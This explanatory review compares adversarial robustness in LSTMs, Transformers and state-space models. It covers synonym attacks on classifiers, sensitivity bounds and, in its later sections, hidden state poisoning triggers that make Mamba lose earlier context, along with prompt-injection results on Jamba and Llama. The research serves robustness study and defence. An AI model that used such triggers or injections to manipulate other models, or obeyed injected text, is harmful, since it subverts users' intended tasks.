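Many successful attacks also changed what the reviews meant. Hsieh and colleagues asked people to label reviews altered under a constraint that kept the attacked model's representation of the sentence similar. The readers gave the original label 52.1% of the time for attacks on the LSTM, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 68.8% of the time for attacks on BERT. Because the two models represent sentences differently, the constraint did not limit both sets of attacks in exactly the same way.

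On textual entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time against the LSTM and 75% against BERT. But BERT was also more accurate (83.5% compared with 76%), and the small BERT was too inaccurate to include. This result therefore doesn't show whether BERT was harder to attack because of its architecture or its pretraining.

Larger pretrained models remain easy to attack when the attacker can change more words. TextFooler, a synonym attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), reduced the accuracy of Bouri and Saoud's BERT baseline on IMDB from 92.1% to 10.3%. Yoo and colleagues tested six search methods on BERT and LSTM classifiers and found beam search and particle swarm search the most effective when running time was not a concern.

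### Why attention might limit the damage

Hsieh and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. In a single attention layer, the score that determines how much position i draws on position j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ Q Kᵀ x_j

where Q and K are learned matrices. Replacing token j changes only one score for each other position i. If the embeddings are random unit vectors in d dimensions and the replacement moves x_j by at most δ, the average size of that score's change is at most

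‖Q‖ ‖K‖ δ / √d

For d = 768, the factor 1/√d is about 0.036, so the scores at most positions change only slightly unless the matrices have large norms. In a recurrent network, by contrast, replacing one token can change every later state.

The comparison is incomplete because it quantifies the change in attention scores but not the change in recurrent states. In a stable recurrent network, a token's effect fades as more tokens follow. Real embeddings also aren't random unit vectors, and a change in one attention layer can spread to every position through later layers. The one-word attacks on reviews changed the representations by an average of 83% of their original length in the LSTM and 56% in BERT. These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of attention because BERT was pretrained.

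### Sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how often changing one token changes a classifier's output. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, use sequences of n bits and define it as

S(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

where x and i are random. Take the majority function of three bits. Flipping any one bit of 000 or 111 leaves the majority unchanged. For each of the other six inputs, two of the three possible flips change it. In total, 12 of the 24 flips change the output, so the sensitivity is 0.5.

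| Function of three bits | Sensitivity | Inputs an attacker can change with one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all three bits are 1 | 0.25 | 4 of 8 |
| Copy of the first bit | 0.33 | 8 of 8 |
| Majority | 0.50 | 6 of 8 |
| Parity (odd or even number of 1s) | 1.00 | 8 of 8 |

The table shows why low sensitivity does not guarantee robustness. Copying the first bit is less sensitive than taking the majority, but an attacker who flips the first bit succeeds on every input. In general, for n-bit inputs and sensitivity S, the share of inputs vulnerable to one flip lies between S and nS. For 20 bits and a sensitivity of 0.05, that share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

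Bhattamishra and colleagues first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, Transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions with very low sensitivity. With the smaller initial weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity, but it was still lower in Transformers.

They then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but ended much lower in the Transformers. Since the labels had no pattern, the difference reflects which of the many functions that fit the data each architecture tends to find. Sensitivity also rose during training on two sets of film reviews.

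A preference for low-sensitivity functions helps only if the target function also has low sensitivity. When the label depended on a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, Transformers learned the rule almost perfectly, while LSTMs overfitted. Transformers struggle with full parity, where every bit matters, and recurrent networks do better.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) connects this preference to robustness against random errors in the input. If a Transformer has learned an accurate function with low sensitivity, a few random bit flips will rarely change its prediction. This argument is much weaker for attacks, because an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

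### State-space models as recurrent networks

Recurrence has returned to large language models through state-space models, which update a hidden state at each token. S4, an early example, uses the rule

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

with the same matrices at every step and no activation function inside the update. A token can add to the state, but can't change how quickly earlier information fades.

Bouri and Saoud trained an S4 classifier that labelled 88.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. With growth-bound training, its accuracy was 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under the particle swarm attack. The bidirectional LSTM with the same type of training had accuracies of 76.8% and 84.3% under these attacks, respectively. This single comparison does not suggest that removing the activation function from the recurrence makes a classifier easier to protect.

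Mamba, introduced in 2023, lets the current token control the decay. Its update, as given by Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, is

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

where Δ_t = log(1 + e^(z_t)), z_t is a learned linear function of the layer's current input, and A is diagonal. B̄_t sets how strongly the input enters the state. For a coordinate where A is −1, the formulas simplify to

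h_t = σ(−z_t) h_{t−1} + σ(z_t) B x_t

The first factor is a sigmoid gate like the LSTM's forget gate, but with the sign reversed, so a large z_t erases the old content. An LSTM's forget gate also depends on the previous hidden state, and its input gate can change independently. In this Mamba coordinate, the same number controls both gates, so a token that erases the old content also writes strongly.

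### Hidden state poisoning

Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether a short inserted phrase, or trigger, can make such a model lose what it read earlier. Suppose every token in a trigger of length L reduces the old state to at most a fraction ρ of its size. After the trigger, at most ρ^L of the old state remains. If the last token contributes an amount of size m, that contribution exceeds what is left of the old state once

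L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ)

For an old state 100 times as large as m, three tokens are enough if ρ is 0.1, and seven if ρ is 0.5.

This argument applies to ordinary text as well as to triggers. In Mamba-2, a later version with one decay factor per group of coordinates, every token normally shrinks the old state, so any long enough text satisfies the condition. The attack depends on finding tokens that shrink that state unusually fast.

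The benchmark, RoBench-25, tests memory with 120 abstracts from NeurIPS 2025 papers, each paired with two true-or-false questions. Each prompt contains one abstract, a trigger, up to six unrelated abstracts and a question about the first abstract. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every answer is correct. Seven triggers were short English phrases that an attacker could write without access to the model.

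The table gives scores from prompts that also reminded the model about the first abstract before the question. Jamba and Nemotron are hybrids that combine state-space and attention layers.

| Model | Type | Without a trigger | Range over seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | State-space | 0.275 | 0.083–0.275 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | State-space | 0.117 | 0.058–0.267 |
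| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.058 | 0.000–0.217 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | Hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

Without the reminder, the triggers cut Mamba's average score by 62%, from 0.242 to 0.091. This corresponds to a drop in accuracy from only about 62% to 55%, because Mamba answered many questions wrongly even without a trigger. Across all prompt versions, five of the seven triggers caused statistically significant losses of 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

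The contrast with Transformers is hard to interpret. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it already scored close to chance, so its score could not fall much. SmolLM3 had almost perfect scores, but it had also been trained to follow instructions, which Mamba had not. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no comparable open Mamba model with such training, and say that they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism.

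One experiment suggests that an instruction to forget does not fully explain Mamba's loss of accuracy. A trigger written as a false model answer reduced accuracy by 7.5 points when it included a statement that the earlier text was gone, and still reduced it by 5.4 points when the statement was that the text was safely stored.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Le Mercier and colleagues searched for triggers that almost completely overwrote the state in Mamba's first layer, but most of these did less damage than the English phrases. They also report a correlation of −0.97 between benchmark scores and the size of the output of a middle layer, block 29. This figure appears to include a scoring error, corrected elsewhere in the paper, that removed the first letter of every answer after one trigger and so gave that trigger a score of zero. For the version of the prompt used in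 the table, the correlation is −0.97 with that zero but only about −0.1 with the corrected score. Searching for triggers that increased the block's output did produce an effective attack, so the layer may still play some part.

Mamba-2 was vulnerable to more specific phrases. A search guided by another language model tried 95 triggers, and 37 of them reduced Mamba-2's score to zero. Since its accuracy was only about 56% without a trigger, the loss was again roughly ten percentage points.

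### What attention adds to a hybrid

Attention layers can access earlier tokens even after the state-space layers have lost information about them. This may explain why the English triggers had no effect on Jamba and only one clearly hurt Nemotron. But both hybrids also had more parameters than Mamba and were trained to follow instructions, which could also explain the difference.

One optimised trigger, which contained a special marker that separates documents, reduced Jamba's score to zero. It had the same effect on Pythia, a pure Transformer, so this result isn't evidence of a weakness specific to recurrence. Llama models and SmolLM3 resisted the trigger.

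Le Mercier and colleagues offer further evidence from prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text the model processes. Adding a combination of misleading phrases before the hidden instruction raised the attack's success measure from 0.490 to 0.743 on Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the measure fell from 0.272 to 0.165.

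But a false model answer alone, the kind of phrase that caused most of the damage to Mamba, raised the measure by 46% on the larger Llama and 45% on Jamba. The difference between architectures therefore depends heavily on which phrases the attacker uses.

These experiments measure retrieval and whether models follow injected instructions, not whether replacing a few tokens changes a classifier's label. Erasing earlier evidence could help an attacker if the remaining tokens favour the wrong class, but a classifier that has lost the evidence may also give the correct label by chance. Le Mercier and colleagues leave other model families to future work, so the results do not cover recurrent language models such as RWKV and xLSTM.
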